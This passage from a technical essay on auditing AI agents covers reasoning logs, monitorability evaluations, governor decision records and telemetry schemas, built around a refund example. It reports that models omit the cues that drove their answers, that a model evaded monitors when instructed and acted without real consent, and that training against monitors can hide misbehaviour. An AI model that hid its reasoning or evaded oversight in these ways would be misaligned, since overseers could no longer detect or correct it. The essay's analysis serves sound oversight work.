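All three record types share the same outer fields: an event identifier, a class, a timestamp, and the identifiers of the execution trace and span to which the event belongs. An auditor can use these fields to match related records. In the refund case, a contextual record would show that the order system returned 1 March as the delivery date, a cognitive record would contain the claim that the request was in time, and an operational record would show the payment call that followed. If the delivery date was wrong, the auditor could use the contextual record to trace the fault to the order system; if it was right, the auditor would look for the fault in the agent.

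The package adds this logging by wrapping the agent's methods while the program runs, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. It finds reasoning by looking for markers, tags or named fields in the model's response. When it finds none, it passes the response through and writes no cognitive record. If a provider returns an empty field, the missing record would again leave it unclear whether the model had reasoned.

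Two design choices limit the package's usefulness for auditing. AlSayyad and colleagues list faithfulness to the agent's internal behaviour among the properties of a record, but the package can capture only text that reaches it, which for a rented model is usually a summary written by another model. Its wrapper also stores summaries of arguments and results to keep records short. A summary such as "two arguments, result: success" would omit the exact amount, which an auditor of P2 needs. AlSayyad and colleagues report no tests of the package, so its low overhead and value to investigators remain design goals.

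### Inferring reasoning that the model never wrote

Rombaut and colleagues use a method called Watson to infer a reasoning path from prompt to output after the run. Watson generates candidate paths with a copy of the model that has the same settings. Some models can directly fill the gap between a given beginning and end. With others, Watson has the copy reason step by step from the original prompt and discards every attempt that ends in a different answer.

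Watson finds out which parts of the prompt influenced the output by hiding one part at a time and measuring how much the probabilities of the original output change. If hiding the delivery date barely changed the probabilities of the refund agent's output, a path that relies on that date would be suspect. Another language model compares each path with the most and least influential parts of the prompt, then accepts or rejects the path. Watson repeats this until it has enough accepted paths (at least ten in the experiments), then summarises what they have in common.

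The researchers first tried the method on two software bugs that an agent had looked for in the wrong files. In both cases, the inferred reasoning showed that the agent's focus was wrong, a developer turned this into a hint, and the agent then found the right file. But the hints were quite direct. One told the agent not to look in a certain directory and named the method to examine.

The larger tests compared hints based on Watson's reasoning with hints based on the answer alone:

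| Task | Correct with answer-only hints | Correct with Watson's hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, three samples of 374 | 59.4%, 59.4%, 60.7% | 58.8%, 61.0%, 63.3% |
| Bug location, AutoCodeRover | 71 of 103 | 75 of 103 |
| Bug location, OpenHands | 33 of 57 | 34 of 57 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The exam figures are for first attempts with the gap-filling method; the step-by-step method also produced one fall and two rises.

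In a test more directly relevant to auditing, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, once with its written reasoning switched on and once with it off, then used Watson to infer the reasoning behind the second run's answers. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 of 374 questions, which is 82%, although the paper prints 76.2%. A language model judged the inferred and written reasoning equivalent in 212 of those 307 cases (69.1%), but in only 3 of the 67 where the answers differed.

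These figures measure how closely two runs of one model resemble each other. They cannot show that Watson recovered the causes of the second run, because that run left no reasoning to compare with. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that the 95 mismatches may count in Watson's favour, since written reasoning can be unfaithful. But if both matches and mismatches support the method, the test cannot count against it. An auditor may use an inferred path as a lead for further checks, such as rerunning the case with a different delivery date, and should label it as an inference in the file.

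### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the output

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know at least one true cause of the output, and the simplest way is to plant one. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers gave models subtle cues towards an answer. When a model changed its answer to fit the cue, the cue had clearly affected it, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned the cue. Rombaut and colleagues report that models adopted the suggested answers but left the cue out of their justifications. This established that a fluent, relevant explanation can omit the factor that decided the outcome. The finding does not give a rate for current agents, because it is more than a year old and concerns answers to questions.

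Later work examines the more practical question of whether a monitor that reads the reasoning trace can detect a property of the agent's behaviour. OpenAI calls this monitorability. For Astra, OpenAI used a set of evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. The evaluations have three designs. Some introduce a change, such as a hint, and the monitor must judge whether it influenced the answer. Others use problems with few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. The rest use outcomes that a program can verify, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding test, and the monitor must detect them.

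The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the good ones.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning generally made detection easier. This is the best evidence that a reasoning trace adds useful information to a log, but the result depends on access to the full reasoning text, which OpenAI's customers lack.

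The same evaluations show that the reasoning text is becoming less useful to the monitor. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, both when the monitor read only the reasoning and when it saw everything. Most of the difference came from shorter reasoning traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed with longer traces, but it remained in two environments where a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change, much as in the 2025 experiments.

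Detection from actions alone improved. Some of the improvement was real, since Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them, but some came from quirks of the tests. In one environment, the difference came mostly from two GPT-5.6 Sol runs that had confused the monitor. The monitor was also GPT-5.6 Sol, which may interpret its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's. The comparison between the two models is therefore less certain than the finding that reading the reasoning helps detection.

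One environment resembles P2 because it tests whether an agent gets confirmation before acting. When OpenAI's researchers read the cases the monitor had missed, they found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. In some, the user gave approval in a later message, which a monitor limited to the reasoning could not see. An auditor who had the refund agent's reasoning but not the reviewer's answer would make the same mistake.

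OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. Among reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A trace that a model can readily reshape is less dependable evidence of how it reached a result, though these figures do not show that Astra reshapes its reasoning unprompted. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to in tests.

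With written reasoning switched off, Astra could complete far more tasks than earlier models could. When a model needs to write out intermediate steps to solve a problem, those steps are likely to show something about how it reached the answer. But a current model can probably do routine work, such as comparing two dates and checking an amount against $200, without writing any steps. The reasoning recorded beside a refund may therefore have contributed little to the decision, even if every sentence in it is true.

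OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning. It also reports that Astra stays within safety and security limits better than its predecessor. Both can be true, because a model can behave better on average and still leave less evidence when it misbehaves.

For an auditor, an admission in an agent's reasoning is much stronger evidence of a violation than the lack of one is of compliance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 refund runs, the agent disregards the deadline in 100. It admits this in its reasoning in 30 of those runs, and 9 of the other 900 contain text that looks like an admission. Of the 39 runs with an apparent admission, 30 (77%) are violations. Of the 961 without one, 70 (7.3%) are violations, so finding no admission lowers the auditor's estimate only from 10% to 7.3%. An organisation that clears runs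 because their reasoning looks clean is relying on the weaker inference.

### The dispute over logging reasoning at all

Supporters of logging reasoning argue that it can expose an error or an intention before any harm occurs. In the refund case, c2 and c5 both appear in the text before the payment proposal, so a check that counted the days could have alerted the governor. The reasoning can also help tell apart faults that look identical from outside. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms, which would be hard to distinguish from a less capable model by its actions alone.

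When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, and sometimes (27%) went ahead although it had received only automated messages. A log of actions would have shown a request, a reply and then an action, which resembles an approval. In some of those cases, however, Astra's reasoning trace identified the messages as automated, which showed that it had not mistaken them for a person's consent. The Institute cautions that Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so its behaviour outside the test could differ.

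The opposing view is that a log should contain inputs, decisions and effects, but not reasoning. Omitting the reasoning loses nothing for P1 and P2, because no structural policy requires a reason. OpenAI's own evaluations indicate that, for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, a monitor could flag highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. Recorded reasoning may also repeat a customer's personal details, and a plausible but wrong explanation can lead an investigator away from the real cause. In any case, most deployers have access only to a summary of the reasoning.

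These are strong objections to relying on reasoning for a verdict, but weaker objections to keeping it. A shop can use reasoning to hold a payment, but not to approve one. If the text suggests a breach, the governor holds the payment, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A payment whose reasoning looks clean still needs its date check and its approval, so misleading reasoning cannot release money. Afterwards, the same text helps the shop choose between repairing a date calculation and rewriting the agent's instructions. An auditor can also count conflicts between the reasoning and the action, such as when the agent states that approval is needed and then pays without it.

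Where the reasoning is unreadable, the shop should focus on the structured form. A stated delivery date that software can compare with the order system is more useful to an auditor than a paragraph of summary.

### Why training against the log can make it less informative

Storing a model's reasoning does not change the model. The risk begins when someone uses the log to reward or penalise the model. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its own open-weight agent (trains it further on the shop's data) and lowers the score of every run whose reasoning states that a large refund needs no approval. The agent can score better by seeking approval, or by omitting the sentence and proposing the same payment. Training may reinforce either change because the penalty applies to the text.

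A simple product shows why the shop might not notice. If N is the number of runs, b the share that misbehave and m the share of those that a monitor flags, then, leaving false alarms aside,

flagged runs = N × b × m

Training against flags reduces the product of b and m. The fall may come from a smaller b, which is what the shop wants, or from a smaller m, which leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the log less useful. The shop cannot tell which has happened from the number of flags alone.

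The same ambiguity affects published results. In a simulation on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often. But if, hypothetically, it caught 40% of Astra's cases and 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the true numbers would be about 85 for Astra and 91 for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost no improvement. Such a large drop in detection is unlikely for severe actions that are visible without the reasoning, and Astra also did better in separate OpenAI evaluations. Still, the same report documents lower monitorability for Astra, so the drop in flags is not enough to conclude that misbehaviour halved.

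A policy of never training on reasoning may not fully prevent the problem. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's reasoning was under no significant direct pressure of this kind, yet its controllability rose during training. The company has not established why, but notes that the model's ability to do tasks without written reasoning grew at the same time. OpenAI also tracks how often Astra's reasoning mentions grading or monitoring as training proceeds, because such thoughts may stop appearing legibly in the text.

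Deployers can create a milder form of the same pressure without training. If the shop adds an instruction never to write that approval is unnecessary, c6 will probably disappear from the logs, whether or not the agent handles large refunds better. To find out whether the agent has improved, the shop would have to measure b from records the agent does not write, such as the payment processor's list of refunds matched against the reviewers' approvals.

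## Recording the governor's decisions

A governor that runs as separate software produces another record that the agent does not write, and this record shows why a step went ahead. Many agent projects keep no such record. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 40% of the projects it surveyed kept no trail of security events. Another 20% kept structured records of times, identities and operations, and only 5% kept records designed to reveal tampering.

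### A decision record for the $240 refund

For the refund case, a decision record could contain these entries, with invented identifiers and times:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay refund, order 5512, $240, first attempt |
| Evidence shown to the governor | Order number, amount, customer account; no delivery date |
| Policy version | Refund policy, version 7, no waiver in force |
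| Rules | P2 matched; P1 not evaluated |
| Outcome | Escalate |
| Reason | Amount of $240 exceeds $200 |
| Time relative to execution | Decision at 14:02:07, before any dispatch |
| Reviewer | Staff account 17; saw the amount and the customer's name; answered "refused" at 14:31:40; gave no reason |
| Override | A manager could have released the payment; nobody did |
| Final effect | No dispatch; the payment processor lists no transfer |

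The rules entry covers P1 as well as P2 because a governor may stop at the first rule that matches. If the record named only P2, an auditor would have to guess whether the refund had passed P1 or the governor had never tested it. The evidence entry explains the gap, because the governor could not have counted the days without a delivery date. The shop should store the values as well as a pointer to the order system. Otherwise, if someone later corrects the delivery date, the auditor will see evidence that the governor never had.

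Records of authority should also show what was granted as well as what was requested. In a refund example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, one agent asks that a second agent be given the refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000. The check grants neither, because the first agent had no payment right to pass on. A record of the request alone would suggest that the second agent could pay.

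The time entry must show that the decision came before the payment, but clocks on two machines may disagree. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats the time in its minimal event record as a local assertion and adds a reference to the previous record, so the order of events does not depend on clocks alone.

The log needs a little more from the reviewer than a name and an answer. Cognitive Core, Seck's governed design, tracks each review through a set of states that distinguish a rejection from a timeout. No money moves in either case, but only the rejection is a person's decision. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) calls for every human intervention to be recorded with a rationale, the reviewer's name, and the model and prompt versions. The auditor could have learned from a rationale beside "refused" whether the reviewer noticed the dates.

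An override reverses a decision the governor has already made, as when a manager releases a payment the governor blocked. The refusal in the refund case was not an override, because the governor had left the question to the reviewer. The field should also show who could have overridden the decision. If nobody had that power, an auditor can't tell from the absence of overrides whether people agreed with the governor.

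### The point that decides and the point that enforces

Often one component decides whether a tool call may proceed and another enforces the decision. Security engineers call the first a policy decision point and the second a policy enforcement point. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes this split for agents that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. A gateway between the agents and their tools sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool, the arguments and session details to a policy engine, then passes or refuses the call based on the engine's decision.

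Separating the policy engine from the gateway lets an organisation apply one set of rules to many tools, but either can fail on its own. The engine may return "deny" while a faulty gateway lets the call through.

Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source policy engine, and Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* documents the events it can report. Most of the decision record has a counterpart there:

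| Decision record | Field in Open Policy Agent's log |
|---|---|
| Proposed action and evidence | The input to the policy query |
| Policy version | The revision of each policy bundle |
| Rules that applied | Rule identifiers, if the policy's authors assigned them |
| Outcome and reason | The result, in whatever form the policy returns it |
| Time | A timestamp |
| Link to the rest of the run | Execution trace and span identifiers |
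| Reviewer, override and final effect | No dedicated field |

The last row follows from the split because the engine answers queries but has no record of what the gateway, the reviewer or the payment system does next. A shop that keeps only these logs can show what its policy returned for the $240 refund, but it needs the gateway's entry to show that the call stopped.

The logs can also lose events. Open Policy Agent lets operators cap the number of events per second and discards any excess. Operators can also write rules that drop events, and one example in the documentation drops the event for every allowed request to a particular rule. If the refund shop copied that example to save space, it would delete the entries for its silent errors, all of which the governor allowed. Masking is safer because the event lists the path of any password or other sensitive field that an operator removes,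 so an auditor can tell a deleted value from one that was never there.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each enforcement point to report whether it carried out its instruction. The report goes into the same evidence record as the decision, the policy clauses behind it and the full chain of delegation. An auditor could then find an unenforced "deny" without having to match two logs.

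An approval can also identify the exact action it authorizes. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for electricity grid operators, tested on a simulation of the Greek transmission network. When an action with side effects needs approval, the system issues a single-use token tied to the user, session, tool and exact arguments. With such a token, a reviewer's approval of $240 could not be used to release $2,400.

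The researchers used the audit trail to check four rules, one of which was that no action requiring approval runs without it. The rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models. When the researchers removed the governance layer, the same model acted without waiting in all 45 runs that should have waited for approval. This is good evidence that the layer, rather than the model's caution, prevented unapproved actions in these tests. It does not show whether the operators' approvals were sensible.

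### Replaying a decision

An auditor can test a rule-based governor by running its policy again. The decision is a function of three things:

decision = f(policy version, input, outside data)

If the record preserves all three, the replay should return the original outcome. Outside data causes most of the difficulty. Suppose P1 counted the days from delivery to the current date rather than to the request date. A refund requested on day 20 would pass when first checked, but fail when the auditor replayed it a year later, on day 385.

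Open Policy Agent can store the inputs and outputs of functions whose results may change, such as web requests, so that a replay can reuse them. But if this data makes an event too large to upload, the engine removes the data and sends the rest of the event. Decisions that used the most outside data are therefore the most likely to lose the data needed to replay them.

*Brain API* (2026) describes a governor that ranks several ways of serving a request and selects the highest-ranked one that policy allows. The governor's record contained answers to all six of the paper's audit questions, while an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests contained answers to two. The comparison favored the governor because two of the questions concern alternatives that an ordinary admission check never receives.

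The paper also claims that an auditor can verify a decision without the policies or the original inputs, by recomputing the selection from the record. But this verifies only the last step. If the record wrongly shows that a payment passed P2, recomputing will return the same selection and won't reveal the error.

If the governor is itself a language model, the record also needs the exact model version, the complete prompt (including the policy text and the evidence) and the sampling settings, which control how random the output is. Even then, a replay may return a different answer. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the same governance query can lead to different decisions across runs. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

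Replaying such a governor's decision many times shows how typical the original outcome was. Escalating the $240 refund in 19 of 20 replays would make the original decision typical, while 11 of 20 would mean it was close to random. This variation also means that an agent can unintentionally get a wrong proposal through by retrying. If the governor blocks the proposal 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries up to three times has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of getting it through. Linking each retry to the blocked attempt before it would expose this pattern.

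A model-based governor can also give its reasons in prose, which is convenient for a reviewer. Like any reasoning trace, these reasons may not reflect what drove the output. If the governor blocks an action and gives the reason "The amount exceeds $200", an auditor can check the amount, but the stated reason does not prove that the governor would have allowed $190.

Bandara and colleagues go further and place the governor inside the agent, which consults its rules before each consequential action and then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. They draw on research on organisations, in which people comply more reliably with rules they have internalised than with rules that others enforce. They concede that the analogy is weak in an important way, because a language model reads the rules afresh each time and does not internalise them as an employee does. The arrangement also merges the agent's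 record and the governor's into one, which matters to an auditor. If the agent misreads the delivery date, it can carry the same error into its compliance check. Qin and colleagues keep the governor outside the agent so that engineers can test and change it without altering the agent, which seems the better choice for payments.

Many designs combine the two kinds of governor. *AgentTrust* (2026) first checks each tool call against 170 rules and seven known attack sequences. It calls a language model only for ambiguous cases, and caches the model's answers to save time. A record from such a system should show whether the decision came from a rule, a fresh model call or a cached answer, because each must be replayed differently.

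### Cognitive Core

Seck published Cognitive Core in April 2026 as a design for institutional decisions such as insurance appeals and loan changes. It breaks a decision into nine types of step, including retrieving evidence, verifying rules, weighing options and challenging a conclusion. Each type returns a fixed set of fields. A verification step, for example, lists the rules it checked and any violations. In the refund case, this would put the missing P1 check in the record without anyone having to look for it.

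The software around the model calculates several signals from these fields. Two of them are simple ratios:

evidence completeness = sources that returned data ÷ sources specified

rule coverage = rules checked ÷ rules that apply

If the refund governor had checked P2 but not P1, rule coverage would be 1/2. The model also rates the quality of its reasoning and the certainty of its conclusion, but these ratings get a weight of 40%. Seck argues that a model cannot inflate the calculated signals by asserting confidence. A high confidence score alone would not change them, but the list of checked rules also comes from a model's output, so a model that wrongly listed P1 as checked would raise the coverage.

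A third set of signals, called coherence flags, identifies problems that appear only when steps are compared with one another. A critical flag marks the conclusion as unwarranted, whatever its score. Such a flag could detect the conflict between c4 and c6, but how useful it would be for triggering review would depend on how often it missed real conflicts or reported false ones.

A governing step then reads the accumulated record and assigns one of four review tiers:

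- Auto: the decision proceeds.
- Spot check: the decision proceeds, and a reviewer may examine it as part of a 10% sample.
- Gate: the decision waits for a reviewer's approval.
- Hold: the system suspends the decision at the strictest tier.

The governing step can raise the tier above the default but cannot lower it, and the tier then stays fixed for that case. Because this step is a language model call, the tier is not fully replayable, though many of its inputs are.

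When a model chooses the next step, the system records the choice and the stated reason before the step runs. If the system crashes halfway through a check, the record still shows what it was about to do. Recording the reason first also means it cannot be a justification written after the result was known. Some transitions are fixed in code, so they are not evidence of a model's preference. A finished draft always goes to a challenge, and a draft that survives always goes to the governing step. Each ledger entry includes a hash of the previous one, forming a hash chain.

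### Four measures of a governor

Judging a governor requires comparing its decisions with what should have happened. In a hypothetical month, the refund agent makes 1,000 proposals. A proposal is right if the payment should go ahead after any approval the policy requires, and wrong otherwise.

| | Allowed at once | Escalated | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 780 | 90 | 30 | 900 |
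| Wrong proposals | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 790 | 150 | 60 | 1,000 |

The governor stopped the 210 proposals it escalated or blocked. Suppose also that customers contested 20 of the 60 blocks, and a reviewer reversed 15 of those 20.

| Measure | Definition | Result | Needs ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent-error rate | Wrong proposals allowed at once ÷ all wrong proposals | 10/100 = 10% | Yes |
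| False-block rate | Right proposals blocked ÷ all right proposals | 30/900 = 3.3% | Yes |
| Escalation rate | Proposals escalated ÷ all proposals | 150/1,000 = 15% | No |
| Override rate | Decisions a reviewer reversed ÷ decisions a reviewer examined | 15/20 = 75% | No |

The choice of denominator can greatly change how serious the errors look. Ten silent errors are 10% of the wrong proposals but only 1.3% of the 790 proposals that the governor allowed. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would probably prefer to report the lower one.

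Ground truth here means an independent judgment of whether each proposal was right. The decision log contains only the bottom row of the first table, because the governor has no data on which of its decisions were mistakes. Reviewers supply some of the missing judgments, but only for escalated and contested cases. The silent errors are all among the 790 cases that nobody examined.

The shop could have someone check a random tenth of those 790. On average, that would find one of the ten silent errors, and about one time in three it would find none. A spot check of this size can reveal a governor that fails often, but finding no errors is weak evidence that it rarely fails.

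The other two measures are hard to interpret, though they are easy to count. Customers mostly contest blocks they believe are mistaken, so the 20 cases are not typical of the 60, and the 75% override rate can't be applied to all of them. A rate near zero could mean that the governor is accurate or that reviewers accept whatever it decides. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests more modest uses for the same data, such as finding which agent's arguments reviewers reject most often.

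A governor can also reach a perfect silent-error rate by escalating everything. The measures therefore need to appear together.

### What the published tests measure

The two prompting methods in Seck's test on eleven insurance appeals were ReAct and Plan-and-Solve. ReAct normally alternates reasoning with actions, but ran here as a single call to the model. Plan-and-Solve first made a plan and then followed it. The paper's summary and its case-by-case results do not agree:

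| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the summary | 10 (91%) | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |
| Correct, counting the cases | 9 (82%) | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) |
| Silent errors, in the summary | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Silent errors, counting the cases | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The three systems rank in the same order either way. Cognitive Core made no silent errors, but it held seven of the eleven appeals for a person, an escalation rate of 64%. It had decided two of those seven wrongly and five correctly. The four appeals it let proceed were all correct, so it held five of its nine correct decisions. If it had picked seven appeals to hold at random, it would still have caught both errors 38% of the time.

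The comparison with the other methods is even weaker evidence about silent errors, because Seck describes no way for ReAct or Plan-and-Solve to escalate a case, so every wrong answer they gave counted as silent. The test shows that a system with a review stage can catch errors that a system without one cannot, which was predictable without a benchmark. A fairer test would give all three systems the same option to escalate and compare how well they used it. Seck is also the sole author, tested his own system, and selected the cases to expose failures that the system was designed to prevent. He accepts that eleven cases in one field are too few for general claims about accuracy.

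In one appeal, under both prompting methods, the model correctly stated that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria but overturned the refusal anyway. A check that compared the recorded finding with the decision could have detected this conflict and sent the case to a reviewer.

Aegis, described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), is a faster and narrower governor. It intercepts a tool call, extracts all text from the arguments, scans it for 22 attack patterns and then applies the deployer's policies. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a reviewer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common form of attack. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds on a local installation; Uchibeke measured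 53 milliseconds for APort's authorisation check.

The perfect score covers only known categories of attack, and Yuan and colleagues caution that their rules may miss new variants. Scores can depend heavily on which attacks are tested. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another system, reports that its pattern filter alone caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts, which is why further checks follow it. The two test sets differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the filters. Aegis also cannot see calls that bypass its software.

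The refund case would pass the scan because a $240 payment contains no suspicious text. Aegis could hold it only if the shop had written P2 as a policy, and could reject it as late only if the call included the dates. A high score against attacks is therefore weak evidence about the silent-error rate for ordinary business mistakes.

False alarms also matter more in real use than in a benchmark, because wrong proposals are usually rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews Agent-Sentry, which stopped 94.3% of successful attacks on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. If 100 of 10,000 runs were attacks, a governor with those rates would stop about 94 attacks and 485 harmless runs. About 84% of its stops would be mistakes, and reviewers who saw mostly false alarms might soon approve stopped runs by habit.

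### Runs where a rule fired

Comparing logged runs in which a governor's rule fired with runs in which none did can mislead, as Deng (2026) shows in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, a single-author study. Deng classified each step of an agent as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and built a governor that reacts to patterns in the sequence. When a rule fires, the governor adds a warning to the agent's next prompt but does not block anything.

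| Runs | Number | Success rate | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the governor | 101 | 88.1% | 22.2 |
| With the governor, a rule fired | 193 | 96.4% | 16.3 |
| With the governor, no rule fired | 53 | 86.8% | 5.6 |

The success rate was almost ten points higher when a rule fired, but the mean run lengths suggest that this is because early failures ended before a rule could fire. The rule that fired most often requires twelve exploratory steps in a row, so a run that fails at step five can't trigger it and usually falls in the group where no rule fired.

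A rule that does nothing would show the same pattern. Suppose 40 of 100 runs end early, with 6 failures, and the other 60 reach step 12, with 2 failures. If a useless rule fires at step 12, the runs in which it fires will succeed 97% of the time and the others 85%. In a real example from Deng's results, a rule meant to cut off long runs fired in 43 runs, all of which succeeded, but Deng disabled it because long runs turned out to succeed more often than average.

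Comparing all runs before and after deployment avoids this error. The success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, and the average number of tokens per run fell by 44%. Deng kept the agent's instructions unchanged throughout. However, there were so few failures that a rough 95% interval for the improvement in success rate runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points. Both periods also came from one system and were only days apart. Deng acknowledges that the tasks or the user's behaviour may have changed between them, and recommends a randomised test.

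Such a test is simple for a governor that only warns. When a rule's condition is met, the system delivers the warning in a random half of cases and withholds it in the rest. It then compares the two groups, both of which had reached the same point in a run. The decision record needs separate fields for whether the rule matched and whether the governor acted on it. Otherwise, cases where the warning was withheld will look like runs in which the rule never matched.

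The refund shop could not randomly release payments that need approval, but it could run a proposed rule in the background and record what the rule would have decided while the existing policy stayed in force. Cognitive Core includes such a mode for testing new configurations. Reviewers could then judge the refunds on which the rule and the existing policy disagreed, and the shop could estimate the new rule's errors before letting it control any payments.

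## Event schemas and links between records

To compare what two refund policies would have decided on the same cases, a program has to find the amount, the outcome and the policy version in the same place in every entry. An event schema makes this possible by fixing the form of entries in advance. It normally settles:

- the name of each field, so that the amount is always `amount_cents` and never `refund_total`;
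- its type and unit, here a whole number of cents;
- the values it may take, such as allow, block, revise or escalate for an outcome;
- whether every entry must contain it;
- the version of the schema itself.

Free text leaves all of these unspecified. Three components might log the same proposal as "refund of $240 held for sign-off", "pending: 240.00" and "manager to check order 5512". A person can see that they probably refer to one event. A program applying P2 would have to extract the amount from the first and assume a currency for the second, and it would find no amount in the third. A language model could interpret all three, but its interpretation, and therefore the audit finding, might change from one run to the next. With fixed fields, a program can check P2 by searching for payments above 20,000 cents that have no matching approval.

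Required fields also expose faults early, while someone can still repair them. If the currency is mandatory, the logging software can reject an entry without one on the day it appears. But a schema checks only the form of an entry, so an amount of 2,400 cents is valid even if the agent proposed 24,000.

### The refund run as linked records

The refund run can be a small tree of spans, with invented identifiers:

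```
invoke_agent refund-agent     span 1   14:02:01 to 14:31:41
  execute_tool get_order      span 2   returns delivery date, 1 March
  chat                        span 3   generates call_81: pay_refund, $240
  governor_check              span 4   escalates call_81
  human_review                span 5   refuses call_81
```

The governor's span points to a short structured record:

```
{
  "schema": "shop.governor_decision/1.2",
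  "trace_id": "T1", "span_id": "4", "parent_span_id": "1",
  "tool_call_id": "call_81",
  "action": "pay_refund", "order_id": "5512",
  "amount_cents": 24000, "currency": "USD",
  "policy_version": 7,
  "rules_matched": ["P2"], "rules_not_evaluated": ["P1"],
  "outcome": "escalate",
  "decided_at": "2026-04-05T14:02:07Z"
}
```

The trace identifier groups everything in the run, and the parent identifier places the check beneath the agent's span. If the agent had proposed two refunds in one run, both checks would have the same trace and parent identifiers. The tool call identifier shows which proposal the governor escalated and the reviewer refused.

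Links that rely on shared identifiers break easily. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a message format in which a tool call and its response share an identifier. In the document's own example, the response's identifier begins with a stray space, so an exact comparison would find no match.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

The names `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `chat` in the tree come from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, which standardize the names and meanings of span attributes. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post from the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) explains that a common transport format is not enough because two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still mean different things by a model call.

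The conventions describe model calls, the creation and invocation of agents, and the execution of tools. Newer versions add planning steps, workflows and calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each attribute has a requirement level. On model spans and agent invocations, as the conventions stood in April 2026, the main ones were:

| Level | Attributes |
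|---|---|
| Required | Operation name, provider name |
| Conditionally required, for example when available | Requested model, conversation identifier; on agent spans, the agent's identifier, name and version |
| Recommended | Model that generated the response, token counts, sampling settings |
| Opt-in | Input and output messages, system instructions |

The opt-in row contains most of what someone auditing the refund would want. The delivery date is in a tool's response and the $240 is an argument in a generated call, so both are message content. A shop that keeps the defaults will record a span for the model call that proposed the payment, including its duration and token counts, but not the amount. OpenTelemetry makes messages opt-in because they are likely to contain personal data, and it allows software to filter or truncate them.

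The provider name may also be wrong. The software that creates the span sets it from the information available, and a request in OpenAI's format may go through a proxy to another company's model. To establish which system produced the behaviour, an auditor needs the name of the model that responded, which is a recommended attribute but not a required one.

The conventions record little of the content of a model's reasoning. Wang notes that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, and a planning span shows that a planning step ran. Greptime (2026), a database vendor that tracks changes to the conventions, reports that version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens, which helps an auditor interpret a blank reasoning summary.

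Support for policy decisions is weaker. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight standard operation names, but none is for a policy check or a human approval, so the tree above uses two invented names. A harness might report a blocked call as an error, but the only predefined error type is a catch-all called `_OTHER`, so a refusal could look like a crash. The standard event for an evaluator's score and explanation could carry a contradiction score, but a record of a governor's decision needs more, including the policy version and what happened next.

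Many operators keep only a sample of their execution traces to save storage, which can remove the relevant runs altogether. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that software should set when a span begins, for samplers to use: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None indicates whether the step will lead to a refund above $200. A shop that decides at the start of a run whether to keep it therefore cannot select the runs that P2 covers, and should exempt governed steps from sampling.

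### Schema versions

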